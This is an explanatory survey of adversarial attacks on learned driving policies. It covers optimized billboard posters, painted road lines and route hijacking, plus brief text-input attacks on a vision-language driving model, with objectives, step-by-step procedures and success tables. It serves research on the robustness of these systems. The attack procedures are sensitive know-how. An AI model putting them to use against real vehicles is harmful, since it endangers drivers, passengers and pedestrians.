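# Adversarial Attacks on End-to-End and Imitation-Learned Driving Policies

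## Driving policies, how they are attacked and how the damage is measured

A driving policy is the function that maps what a vehicle senses to what it does next. In an end-to-end policy, a single neural network, trained as a whole, turns camera images, sometimes combined with lidar, radar or text, into steering, braking or a planned path. Neural networks are known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) defines as deliberately calculated changes to an input that make a trained network produce an error. Researchers first fooled image classifiers this way, and later used stickers to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. But a car can misread an image for a moment and still drive well, and Boloor and colleagues pointed out that most earlier work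 measured only the prediction error, not whether a vehicle would leave its lane or hit something.

### Kinds of driving policy

The conventional design is the modular stack, which passes data through separately built stages for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control (Kapse, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, 2026). Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge (a US government race for driverless vehicles), ran about thirty modules in six layers (Tampuu, Matiisen et al., *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, 2020). Engineers decide what each stage passes to the next, typically 3D boxes around objects, so they can trace a fault to the module that caused it. But the planner never receives what the boxes leave out, such as headlight reflections that reveal a hidden car at night. Researchers still disagree about whether this structure makes a stack harder to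 attack than an end-to-end policy.

The simplest end-to-end policy maps an image straight to a steering angle. ALVINN did this in 1989 with a camera image of 30 by 32 units, a laser range image of 8 by 32 and one hidden layer of 29 units. NVIDIA later trained a far larger network to steer a commercial car on highways and residential roads. Both networks learned by imitation, in which training adjusts the network until its commands match those a human driver gave in the same recorded situations. Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, has a weakness that attacks can exploit, called distribution shift. The recordings show only situations that a competent driver got into. If the expert always kept near the middle of the lane, the network has no examples of recovering from the edge, and an attack can nudge the car there. Tampuu and colleagues describe the usual remedies: shifting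 and rotating the recorded images as if the car had drifted, adding noise to the expert's steering during recording, or letting the network drive while an expert supplies the correct commands.

Imitation also encourages policies to learn shortcuts. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which accompanies an open camera-only policy, describes two: the copycat problem, where a policy learns to repeat its last action, and target point bias, where it heads for the navigation target it receives as input and gives too little weight to the road.

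A waypoint network outputs the positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds, and a conventional controller turns them into steering and throttle. ChauffeurNet, for example, plans waypoints from a top-down drawing of the scene. An attacker has to change the planned path, but the controller and the next replanned path both tend to smooth out a brief error.

Multi-task planners such as UniAD, a 2023 research model, have distinct modules for perception, prediction and planning within one network. The modules exchange learned features as well as explicit objects, so training on planning errors can also improve the perception module. Having several modules gives an attacker several internal targets.

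A reinforcement-learned agent learns by driving in a simulator instead of copying an expert. It receives rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, and adjusts its policy to increase the total. In attack research, many of these agents receive the positions and speeds of nearby cars instead of images.

The newest kind of driving policy is the vision-language driving model, which is built on a model that processes images and text. When it outputs motion directly, researchers call it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. NVIDIA's Alpamayo takes camera images and a text instruction and returns a trajectory and a short piece of reasoning, such as "slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle". The text instruction is a new input that an attacker can manipulate.

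These kinds overlap. Alpamayo 1 was trained with supervised learning, and Alpamayo 1.5 adds reinforcement learning. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports an argument by Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov that "end-to-end" describes how a network is trained, and that such a network can still have modules.

### What drives on public roads in 2026

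Waymo combines a driving network trained end to end with a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the network as a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a decoder that produces the trajectory from both. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own.

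Tesla describes the opposite choice, an end-to-end system. According to Teslarati, its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that Texas records show 420 Tesla autonomous vehicles and that the company claims one million unsupervised miles. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups Wayve and Waabi with Tesla as end-to-end developers. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that Wayve (2026) began carrying Uber passengers in London in September, with a human supervisor behind the wheel and authorization for 15 vehicles.

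VLAs have reached ordinary customers in China. XPENG (2026) announced in June that its VLA 2.0 was in mass production. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that on September 22 the company began rolling out a new version across its range, including a compressed one for cars with less computing power. This is assisted driving, and the driver remains responsible. In NVIDIA's design for carmakers, a classical stack and a reasoning stack each propose a trajectory, and an arbitration layer picks between them, as NVIDIA's Matt Cragun explained at an event covered in Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

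Companies have mostly not released the weights of their driving policies, with Alpamayo a notable exception. Researchers therefore largely attack academic policies, and it is uncertain how well their results transfer to the companies' fleets.

### The attack as an optimization problem

Almost every attack on a driving policy solves some version of one problem:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(x+\delta)\big)$$

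Here $x$ is the sensor input, $\pi$ the policy, $\delta$ the attacker's change, $S$ the set of allowed changes, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that grows as the driving gets worse. How realistic the attack is depends on $S$, which might allow a tiny change to every pixel, any picture on one billboard, or a couple of black lines on the asphalt.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}$ is less obvious than it looks. The attacker wants a crash, but a crash either happens or it doesn't, which gives a search procedure no hint that it is getting closer. Boloor and colleagues therefore used stand-ins that vary smoothly. With $\theta_F$ the steering angle that the network outputs at frame $F$, and a pattern that stays in view from frame $F_l$ for $\Delta$ further frames, one of their objectives is

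$$\max_{l\in L,\ \delta\in S}\ \sum_{i=0}^{\Delta}\theta_{F_l+i}$$

where $l$ is the pattern's place on the road and $L$ the set of feasible places. Maximizing the sum pushes the car right and minimizing it pushes the car left. Their other two objectives are the total absolute change in steering against a clean run and the distance between the attacked and the clean path. Neither lets the attacker choose the side.

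When the attacker can compute gradients, the standard solver is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the clean image and repeats one step:

$$x^{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^k}\mathcal{L}(\pi(x^{k}))\big)\Big)$$

Each pixel moves by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the clipping keeps it within $\epsilon$ of its original value. At a common setting of $\epsilon$, 8 out of 255 brightness levels, a person will usually notice little or no change.

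PGD of this sort alters the whole image, which nobody can do to a real street. An adversarial patch confines the change to one area and in return drops the limit on its size, so the result is a loud pattern that someone could print. A printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles, in sun and in shade, after the printer has shifted its colors. Expectation over transformations handles this by optimizing the average case:

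$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(A(x,p,t))\big)\Big]$$

The function $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into the image $x$ under a transformation $t$, drawn at random from a set $T$ of plausible viewpoints and lighting conditions. At every step the attacker samples a batch of transformations, averages the gradients over the batch and updates the patch. A patch optimized to work across all of $T$ usually has a weaker effect in any one frame than a patch made for that frame. If $T$ leaves out a condition found on the street, such as rain or motion blur, there is no particular reason to expect the patch to work in it.

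### What the attacker knows and can touch

Computing the gradient in those formulas requires access to the network's internals, and an attack that uses them is white-box. A black-box attacker has two main options: build a substitute network and hope that the pattern transfers to the real policy, or query the real policy and keep whatever works. Querying is slow when each query requires a drive. Boloor and colleagues could not use ordinary gradient methods because every trial meant running a simulator for 20 to 40 seconds, so they used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to pick the next one. In Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues' *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of Alpamayo, the attacker sees only the model's reasoning and trajectories and can change only the text input, by altering capitalization, scrambling words or adding character noise.

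Attacks also differ in where the change is made. A digital attack edits the data after the sensor has recorded it, so the attacker must already have access to the car's electronics or software. Someone with that access could probably do more damage by simpler means, so digital results are best taken as a measure of how sensitive a network is. A physical attack changes the scene itself. Boloor and colleagues wanted theirs to be easy to make, to look unsuspicious and to have a physical consequence. Many "physical" attacks have been carried out only in simulators, where the paint is virtual and the camera images are cleaner than real ones.

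Both of these happen at test time, after the policy is trained. An attacker who can add examples to the training data can instead plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Other attackers leave the images unchanged and use an adversarial traffic participant, a car that drives in a way the policy handles badly even if the policy perceives the car correctly.

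### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded data and the researcher compares its output with what the human driver did. The output does not affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and each action affects what it senses next. Closed-loop testing can make an attack look worse, because small errors push the car into unfamiliar positions, or milder, because the policy can steer back. Waymo compares driving through recorded data to "stepping into a video replay", in which the other cars don't react to what one does.

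Four names recur in the experiments:

- CARLA is an open-source simulator, built on the Unreal game engine, with roads, traffic, pedestrians and simulated cameras; policies drive in it closed-loop.
- nuScenes is a dataset of 1,000 real driving scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore, mostly used open-loop.
- NAVSIM sits in between: the policy plans four seconds ahead from real recorded images, and a simple simulation scores the plan for collisions and progress, with no new images along the way.
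- Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA made of 220 short routes, each built around one situation, such as another car cutting in.

A result on one benchmark may be a poor guide to results on the others. KE:SAI observes that existing fully open driving models either use a single benchmark or need separately tuned weights for each one.

### The usual measures

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
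|---|---|---|
| Steering error | Degrees between the attacked output and the clean or human one | Speed, duration, and whether later frames correct it |
| Average displacement error | Mean distance in meters between planned and recorded waypoints | Direction: a meter toward the curb counts the same as a meter along the lane |
| Collision rate | Share of runs or planned paths that hit something | Near misses, empty-road departures, and crashes that happen without any attack |
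| Route completion | Share of the route that the car covers | Bad driving on the way; a car that stops dead scores low but hits nothing |
| Attack success rate | Share of trials that meet the attacker's goal | What the goal was, and how many tries each trial allowed |

Tampuu and colleagues note that driving data consists mostly of going straight at a steady speed, so the mean error over a dataset can stay small even when a policy fails badly in the few turns.

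Attack success rate needs the most care because its definition can vary even within one paper. ReasonBreak, by Teymoorianfard and colleagues, defines it in two ways. In the open-loop test, the attacker tries up to $N$ corrupted versions of the text, and the trial counts as a success if any of them works. If each try had an independent 5% chance of working, twenty tries would succeed 64% of the time. In the closed-loop test, the model gets one randomly corrupted input at each step, with no search. The attack succeeds if, for some unbroken stretch of the drive, the car's deviation from the reference path exceeds a set threshold after subtracting its deviation without an attack. The subtraction matters because simulated drives vary from run to run. The closed-loop success rate of up to 72% for trajectory attacks therefore counts sustained deviations, and the paper reports collisions, off-road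 driving and wrong-lane driving separately.

### How far one degree takes a car

Steering error is the measure most often reported for image-to-steering networks, and the kinematic bicycle model gives it a physical meaning. The model treats the car as two wheels on a line, of which the front one steers. At speed $v$, with wheelbase $b$ and front-wheel angle $\varphi$, the heading turns at the rate $(v/b)\tan\varphi$, and for small angles the car's sideways displacement after $t$ seconds is

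$$y(t)\approx\frac{v^{2}\tan\varphi}{2b}\,t^{2}$$

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a steady steering error of 1 degree on a straight road moves a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase sideways by $225\times0.01746/5.6\approx0.70$ m in the first second. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of room on each side, so it reaches the lane edge in about 1.1 seconds. The sideways acceleration is only 1.4 m/s², as in a gentle curve, so leaving tire slip out of the model changes the result little. Displacement grows with the square of speed, so at 30 m/s the same error moves the car about 2.8 m in the first second.

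The degree here is measured at the road wheels. Many datasets instead record the angle of the steering wheel, which on a typical car turns about fifteen times as far. One degree of the steering wheel moves the car less than 5 cm sideways in the first second, so a reported steering error is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't say which angle it means.

The driving model in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, computes a new output about every 50 milliseconds, according to Auto.cz's *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle*. A one-degree steering error that lasts for one of these frames turns the car's heading by about 0.27 degrees. If the wheels then return to straight and nothing else happens, the car drifts sideways at 7 cm per second and would need some twelve seconds to reach the lane edge, which gives a working policy more than two hundred frames in which to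 steer back. To take the car out of its lane in 1.1 seconds, an attacker has to hold the one-degree error for about 22 consecutive frames, while the view changes from frame to frame.

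## Billboards that turn the steering

A steering error has to last for many consecutive frames before a car leaves its lane, and a roadside billboard stays in the camera's view for several seconds. Advertisers can rent billboards almost anywhere, and few rules limit what they show. For these reasons, *DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) looked for a single printed image that would mislead a steering network in every frame of a drive-by.

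Research on billboard attacks mostly targets DAVE-2, NVIDIA's 2016 image-to-steering network, or copies and variants of it. DAVE-2 keeps no memory of earlier frames and has no separate stage that detects lanes or other cars, so a pattern anywhere in the image can in principle affect the steering directly.

### How DeepBillboard computes a poster

The attacker needs the network's weights and a video of a car passing the board. The procedure then runs as follows.

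1. **Recording.** The attacker covers the board in a single color, with four corners in a contrasting color, and films it from a passing car. Zhou and colleagues drove past at 10 mph along three slightly different lines (centered, shifted left and shifted right), so that the recordings included views from a car already off course.
2. **Locating the board.** The corners give the board's outline in each frame $i$, and from that a projection $p_i$, which maps the poster onto the right pixels of the frame. The plain surface doubles as a color reference. If yellow with the values (255, 255, 0) appears in the video as (200, 200, 0), the program corrects for the difference of 55.
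3. **Summing over frames.** For every frame, the program computes how each pixel affects the steering error, discards everything outside the board and maps the rest back onto the poster. The sign of the gradient decides whether the poster pushes left or right.
4. **Resolving conflicts.** One frame's gradient may brighten a spot on the poster that another frame's gradient darkens. Each frame may therefore change only the $k$ pixels with the most influence, with $k$ small enough that $n$ frames together change fewer pixels than the poster has. Where two proposals still collide, the program takes the largest gradient, the sum, or the value that helps the total most.
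5. **Keeping to printable colors.** A penalty steers the optimization away from colors that a printer cannot reproduce.
6. **Accepting or rejecting.** The program pastes the changed poster into the frames and runs the network again. It keeps the change if the total error has grown, and now and then keeps a worse one so that the search doesn't get stuck.

With $\Delta$ the poster's pattern, $f$ the network, $A_i$ the correct steering angle for frame $x_i$ and $L$ the steering error, the whole search solves

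$$\arg\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_{i}-L\big(f(x_i+p_i(\Delta)),\,A_i\big)$$

The printing penalty for one pixel $p'$ is its non-printability score, taken over the set $P$ of colors that the printer can produce:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(p')=\prod_{p\in P}|p'-p|$$

The product is zero when the pixel exactly matches any of the printable colors and grows as the pixel moves away from all of them. The poster's score is the sum of these products over its pixels.

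The recorded frames serve the same purpose as the random transformations in expectation over transformations. They contain real blur and lighting, which synthetic transformations can miss, but they cover only the positions from which the car filmed.

### DeepBillboard's results on recorded scenes

Zhou and colleagues tested three variants of NVIDIA's network design, which they call Dave_V1 to Dave_V3, and Epoch, a network entered in a steering competition run by the online school Udacity. They took seven scenes of 20 to 80 frames from three public driving datasets and digitally replaced a sign or billboard in each frame. The smallest board covered 21 by 22 pixels of a 455 by 256 image.

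The mean deviation reached 41.93 degrees in the worst combination of network and scene. Dave_V1 deviated by more than 10 degrees in six of the seven scenes and Dave_V2 by more than 16.7 in all of them. Dave_V3 ranged from 0.44 to 25.01 degrees. Zhou and colleagues credit Dave_V3's robustness to dropout, which switches off random neurons, and to training images cropped to the road surface. Cropping is the more convincing explanation, since engineers normally use dropout only during training. A network trained on the road alone is less likely to react to something beside it.

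The attack worked much better when the billboard appeared larger in the image. In one 80-frame scene, optimizing on the 40 frames closest to the billboard gave clearly better results than optimizing on the 40 farthest away. Allowing more pixels to change per frame usually helped too, except on the distant frames, where the billboard was so small that changes from different frames interfered with each other.

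### DeepBillboard's physical test

For the physical test, the group placed a 6-by-4-foot board beside a straight campus road. They filmed the approach from about 100 feet away, computed posters for Dave_V1, pasted them on the board and filmed again at 20 mph. They did this in sunshine, under cloud and at dusk, with one poster meant to turn the steering left and another to turn it right.

In the table below, "expected" is the mean steering deviation in degrees when the program pastes the pattern digitally into the training videos. "Measured" is the mean deviation on the new video of the printed poster. Both are relative to the network's steering without the attack, and positive values mean left. The next column gives the share of frames in the new video that deviate by more than 19.8 degrees, and the last divides measured by expected.

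| Light | Intended direction | Expected | Measured | Frames over 19.8° | Measured / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.34 | 8.88 | 32% | 38% |
| Sunny | Right | −20.09 | −15.49 | 19% | 77% |
| Dusk | Left | 42.27 | 26.44 | 100% | 63% |
| Dusk | Right | −26.54 | −8.45 | 0% | 32% |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.66 | 4.86 | 0% | 50% |
| Cloudy | Right | −20.40 | −11.37 | 26% | 56% |

Every poster pushed the steering in the intended direction, but by less than expected. In three of the six rows, the effect measured on the street was half the expected effect or less. Zhou and colleagues write that the measured value is in many cases "only slightly smaller" than the expected one, but that fits at most one row.

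The effect of lighting was hard to predict. The left-turning poster was more than five times as strong at dusk as under cloud, but the right-turning poster was weakest at dusk. The error also varied during the approach, which the averages don't show. In sunshine, the left-turning poster caused an average error of only 8.88 degrees, but the error exceeded 19.8 degrees in about a third of the frames, so it must have averaged less than 4 degrees in the rest. The per-frame plot shows the error growing as the billboard fills more of the image.

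Zhou and colleagues get the 19.8-degree threshold from a rough formula. They calculate the sideways distance as speed times duration times the sine of the steering error, as if the car's direction changed immediately by the full error. At 20 mph, a 19.8-degree error then moves the car one meter sideways in a third of a second. The bicycle model gives 0.56 m in the same time if the error is in the angle of the road wheels. Udacity's recordings contain the angle of the steering wheel, and if the network's outputs are on that scale too, the car moves less than 4 cm.

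A lasting error would make up for much of this. At 20 mph the car takes 3.4 seconds to cover the last 100 feet, and the dusk error of 26.44 degrees, held for all of that time, would move it about 5 m sideways even if the angle is measured at the steering wheel rather than the front wheels. But it's not known whether the error would have lasted. The group had no autonomous vehicle, so a person drove the car straight past the board and the network processed the video afterwards.

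### PhysGAN: a poster that still looks like an advertisement

Nothing in DeepBillboard's objective makes the poster resemble an advertisement. Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019) tried to fix this in *PhysGAN* with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. This pushes the generator toward images that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones.

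PhysGAN first passes a clip of 20 frames through the early layers of the steering network itself, so the generator starts from the features on which the steering depends. The generator outputs one poster, and the discriminator compares it with the original advertisement. The program then warps the poster onto the sign's four corners in every frame, runs the steering network on the altered clip and updates the generator. The generator minimizes the sum

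$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{GAN}+\lambda\,\beta\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\ell\big(f(X_{orig}),f(X_{adv})\big)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{GAN}$ measures how easily the discriminator spots the fake, $\ell$ is the difference in steering between the original clip $X_{orig}$ and the altered one $X_{adv}$, $\lambda$ weighs the two goals and $\beta$ sets how quickly the steering term fades. The exponential shrinks toward zero as the steering error grows. Once the error is large, making it larger brings almost no gain, and further training mostly improves the poster's looks.

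Kong and colleagues attacked DAVE-2 and two Udacity competition networks, Cg23 and Rambo, after rebuilding all three to take 20 frames at once. They altered a McDonald's sign and an Apple Watch advertisement. Across seven recorded scenes, DAVE-2's largest steering error in any frame was 11.6 to 17.7 degrees with the altered signs, compared with 0.7 to 3.2 degrees with the originals. A one-step gradient attack confined to the sign produced errors of 2.9 to 8.0 degrees, but it is a weak baseline because its pattern came from only the middle frame of the clip.

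For the physical test, the group trained DAVE-2 on videos of one drive-by, then filmed the printed posters on the same straight road at 20 mph, starting 70 feet away. The paper's introduction gives average deviations of up to 21.85 degrees on recorded scenes and 19.17 in the physical test, but the results list both figures as the error in a single frame, the worst of 20. Averaged over all 20 frames of the physical test, the error was about 4.8 degrees for the McDonald's poster and 7.2 for the Apple one. The McDonald's poster caused an average error of less than 1 degree in the first nine frames.

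The two posters also pushed the steering in opposite directions. PhysGAN maximizes the size of the steering error regardless of its sign, so the attacker doesn't control the direction of the error.

Kong and colleagues also ran a test in which the car responded to the poster. A human driver drove at 5 mph and copied the computed steering error by hand, with each second of driving standing for one frame. With the PhysGAN poster, the car strayed up to 1.5 m from its path and reached the curb after 10 seconds. It strayed up to 0.47 m with the original sign and 1.09 m with a poster made by an earlier method designed for stickers on road signs, and did not reach the curb in either case. This is some evidence that steering errors can add up, but each error lasted a full second, in which a network running 20 times a second would have had 20 chances to correct it.

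### When the car leaves the recorded path

DeepBillboard and PhysGAN both optimize a poster using video from a car that stays roughly in its lane. If the poster works, it steers the car to positions the video doesn't cover, where the pattern may have no effect. A stronger attack moves the car to those positions sooner.

Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, replaced the print with a screen. A camera on the billboard estimates the position and heading of the approaching car, and the screen shows the image computed for that position. To prepare the images, the attacker chooses a path and works out the steering angle $s_i$ that the car needs at each position $i$ along it. The image $M$ then minimizes

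$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{T}\big|N\big(T(f_{i}(C_i,M))\big)-s_i\big|+R(M)$$

Here $f_i$ pastes $M$ into the camera image $C_i$, $N$ is the driving network, $T$ is a random change in position, blur or brightness, and $R$ penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. The program builds the list of positions by repeatedly computing an image, simulating how the car responds and adding the new position.

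The target was a conditional imitation learning network, which takes a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and outputs steering and speed. Its developers had trained it to recover from disturbances, which makes it a harder target than a plain steering network. In the CARLA simulator, Patel and colleagues used a sequence of billboard images to make a car that was driving straight swerve into the oncoming lane, which no single still image could do. The same sequence worked in heavy rain with traffic, where the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. In another scenario, a single still image made a car that should have turned right continue straight toward the billboard. Patel and colleagues demonstrate the attack in two situations but give no success rate over repeated runs, so it's unclear how reliable the method is.

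von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023), in *DeepManeuver*, kept the still image and put the simulator inside the optimization. The car advances one step, the program updates the billboard using every image so far, and the car takes its next step under the influence of the new pattern. At step $n$ the pattern $\eta$ minimizes

$$L_1\big(N(x_n+\eta),\,\text{target}_n\big)+\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}L_2\big(N(x_t+\eta),\,\psi_t\big)$$

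The left term pulls the current steering toward the attacker's target. The sum keeps the network's output in each earlier frame close to $\psi_t$, the steering the car carried out in that frame. Without the sum, an update could improve the attack on the current frame but undo the billboard's effect on earlier frames, which brought the car to its current position.

The simulated car ran a DAVE-2 network that von Stein and colleagues had trained on 82,193 images. They compared three methods: DeepBillboard, which they reimplemented because they found no runnable code; the same method with random image noise and a second recording of the undisturbed drive added; and DeepManeuver. For every combination of road, direction and pattern resolution, they generated 50 billboards and drove past each one ten times. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the car left the road or crashed as intended,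 averaged over the three resolutions.

| Road and intended turn | DeepBillboard | DeepBillboard with noise | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, left | 0.2 | 4.9 | 25.9 |
| Straight, right | 99.1 | 99.3 | 95.9 |
| Right-hand curve, left | 8.9 | 12.0 | 22.9 |
| Right-hand curve, right | 22.8 | 81.2 | 91.9 |
| Left-hand curve, left | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Left-hand curve, right | 25.3 | 32.1 | 40.9 |

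DeepManeuver averaged 47% against DeepBillboard's 26%, a gain of 20.7 percentage points. More than half of that gain, about 12 points, came from the noise and the extra recording, which don't require a simulator in the loop.

The direction of the turn mattered more than the method. On the straight road, all three methods almost always drove the car off to the right, but none reliably drove it off to the left. Von Stein and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained more right turns than left. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't retrain the network on balanced data to check it.

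The experiment also shows that the average steering error can be misleading. On the straight road, DeepManeuver's billboards meant to steer the car left succeeded in 21 to 30% of runs, but the average steering error over all runs pointed slightly to the right because the car drifted right in many of the failures.

DeepManeuver can also try to steer the car through a series of positions. In tests with 25 billboards per maneuver and ten runs per billboard, the car hit the billboard in nearly all collision runs, cut the corner in 68.4% of corner-cutting runs, and changed lanes as intended in just over half of lane-change runs. The lane-change success rate was more than 85% when the car only had to pass within 2 m of the target points instead of 1 m. Generating a pattern from 28 m away took 405 seconds on average, compared with 53 seconds for DeepBillboard.

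### What limits the results

DeepManeuver pasted its pattern onto the camera image rather than fully simulating the billboard, which avoids the lighting and color losses that weakened DeepBillboard's posters outdoors. The attack's success also depended heavily on its settings. In the left-turn test on the straight road, with the optimization starting 24 m from the board, the success rate was 3.4% with no added noise, 45.4% at the best noise level and 9.4% at twice that level.

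The networks tested are the larger limitation. Von Stein and colleagues call DAVE-2 simpler than today's architectures and trained theirs just enough to drive consistently on a single track. They expect all three methods to do worse against a better network. None of the experiments involved a multi-task planner or a vision-language driving model. The attacks also require the target's weights, and Patel and colleagues left black-box versions to future work. Against vision-language models, an attacker can print words instead of an optimized pattern, as The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes.

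## Painted lines and patches on the road

Cropping the camera image to the road surface probably helped one of the networks attacked in DeepBillboard, but it doesn't protect against patterns on the road itself. Researchers have tested plain black lines on end-to-end policies in a simulator and used large patches printed to look like dirt against openpilot, a driver-assistance system.

### Black lines in CARLA

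Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator. Human drivers would ignore such lines because they look like tire marks. The main target was a conditional imitation learning network, the type of policy that Patel's group attacked with a billboard screen. A reinforcement-learned agent committed more infractions than the imitation network under attack, but it also drove worse without one.

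The attacker draws lines on a 200-by-200-pixel canvas that spans the road. Length, width and color are fixed, so a single line has only two parameters, its position across the road and its rotation. A pair of parallel lines has a third, the gap between them, and two independent lines have four parameters.

Boloor and colleagues first tried every combination of parameters on a coarse grid. With steps of 20 pixels, that takes about 375 simulated drives for one line, 1,440 for a parallel pair and 12,960 for two independent lines. In their extended study, they estimated that the largest search would take about 45 days. That looks too high, because at their own figure of 20 to 40 seconds per drive it would take three to six days on a single simulator. Still, each added parameter multiplies the number of drives.

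Bayesian optimization needs far fewer drives. Its statistical model, a Gaussian process, gives a predicted score $\mu(\delta)$ for any untried pattern $\delta$ and the uncertainty $\sigma(\delta)$ of that prediction, on the assumption that similar patterns score similarly. If $y_{\max}$ is the best score so far, the expected improvement from trying $\delta$ is

$$u(\delta)=(\mu(\delta)-y_{\max})\,\Phi(z)+\sigma(\delta)\,\phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu(\delta)-y_{\max}}{\sigma(\delta)}$$

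where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. The first term favors patterns with a high predicted score, and the second favors regions that the search has barely explored. Computing $u$ takes almost no time compared with a simulated drive, so the program can search it thoroughly before each drive.

The group started with 400 random patterns and used the optimizer to select 600 more. This method found more distinct successful patterns than equally long grid or random searches did on right turns, left turns and straight roads.

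### Why right turns failed most often

The table shows the percentage of the 600 optimized drives in which the car entered the opposite lane or hit something, for each of the three objective functions.

| Objective | Right turn: opposite lane | Right turn: collision | Left turn: opposite lane | Left turn: collision | Straight: opposite lane | Straight: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 24.5 | 9.5 | 81.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
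| Path deviation | 40.2 | 24.0 | 35.4 | 0 | 76.2 | 2.5 |
| Absolute steering difference | 100 | 95.2 | 99.8 | 0 | 77.3 | 7.5 |

With the best objective, the absolute steering difference, every drive through the right turn ended up in the opposite lane and 95.2% ended in a collision. Straight roads were the hardest to attack, and 22.7% of those drives had no infraction. Left turns almost always produced lane violations but never a crash, so whether they are easy to attack depends on what counts as success. All of these percentages come from a search that concentrates on patterns similar to ones that already worked, and a random skid mark would do far less.

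The sum of steering angles did badly on straight roads because the network was trained to recover from disturbances. After a push to one side it steered back, so the positive and negative angles cancelled out. On the left turn, a successful pattern also changed the throttle and sent the car farther along the road, which the steering sum doesn't measure.

To find out why right turns were so vulnerable, Boloor and colleagues traced the 200 strongest activations in the network's fifth convolutional layer back to the pixels that caused them. On a normal right turn, these pixels lay mainly along the double yellow center line, and the network's steering output was +0.58, to the right. With two black lines on the road, the pixels lay on those lines and the output was −0.18, to the left. On a normal left turn, the pixels lay along the curb and the output was −0.24. The group concludes that the network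 partly mistook the lines for a curb.

This is plausible, but it rests on three images, and the group didn't retrain the network on roads with more varied markings to check. The shape of the road probably matters too. In right-hand traffic, a car that steers left on a right-hand bend crosses the opposite lane and leaves the road. On a left-hand bend, the same leftward steering only makes the car cut the corner, which would fit the many lane violations without a crash.

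### Hijacking the route

Boloor and colleagues also tried to send the car along a route of the attacker's choice. The network has a separate output branch for each navigation command at an intersection (left, right or straight). The attacker first lets the car drive with the false command and records the steering angles $\vec\Theta_{target}$. Then the attacker restores the true command and searches for painted lines that reproduce the recorded steering:

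$$\min_{l,\delta}\ \lVert\vec\Theta_{\delta}-\vec\Theta_{target}\rVert_1$$

An attack counts as successful only if the car takes the attacker's route without a collision or any other infraction. The success rates at a three-way junction were:

| Correct route | Attacker's route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Straight | 25.9% |
| Left | Straight | 23.7% |
| Straight | Right | 14.8% |
| Left | Right | 14.3% |
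| Right | Left | 1.4% |
| Straight | Left | 0% |

Painted lines easily pushed the car left into a crash, but making it complete a clean left turn was almost impossible. A left turn across a junction requires correct steering for longer, and any mistake disqualifies the run.

All of these results come from CARLA. JackZebra, a newer hijacking attack described in *Beyond Crash* (2026), has worked on a physical test vehicle. The attacker shows one of three patches on a phone screen to turn the vehicle left, keep it straight or turn it right. In one of two test environments, the left patch produced an average steering angle of 20.5 degrees to the left, with a peak of 50 degrees, and the right patch averaged 13.1 degrees to the right. The straight patch brought the steering back close to zero. The vehicle completed the whole sequence in both environments, but two environments are a small sample.

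### How far openpilot was end-to-end

In 2019 and 2020, only part of openpilot's driving was learned. Liang, Jiao and colleagues, in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper for a 2021 workshop, describe its lane centering in three stages. First, a recurrent neural network is trained to suggest a driving path directly from the camera image, as an end-to-end policy is. It also outputs the left and right lane lines and a confidence score for each. A hand-written planner then averages the lane lines and the suggested path, relying more on the path when confidence in the lines is low. Finally, a conventional controller computes the steering angle.

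One of those rules makes brief attacks useless by limiting changes in the steering angle to 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. One corrupted camera frame can therefore change the angle by at most 1.25 degrees, which at 45 mph moves the car sideways by about 0.3 mm before the next frame arrives.

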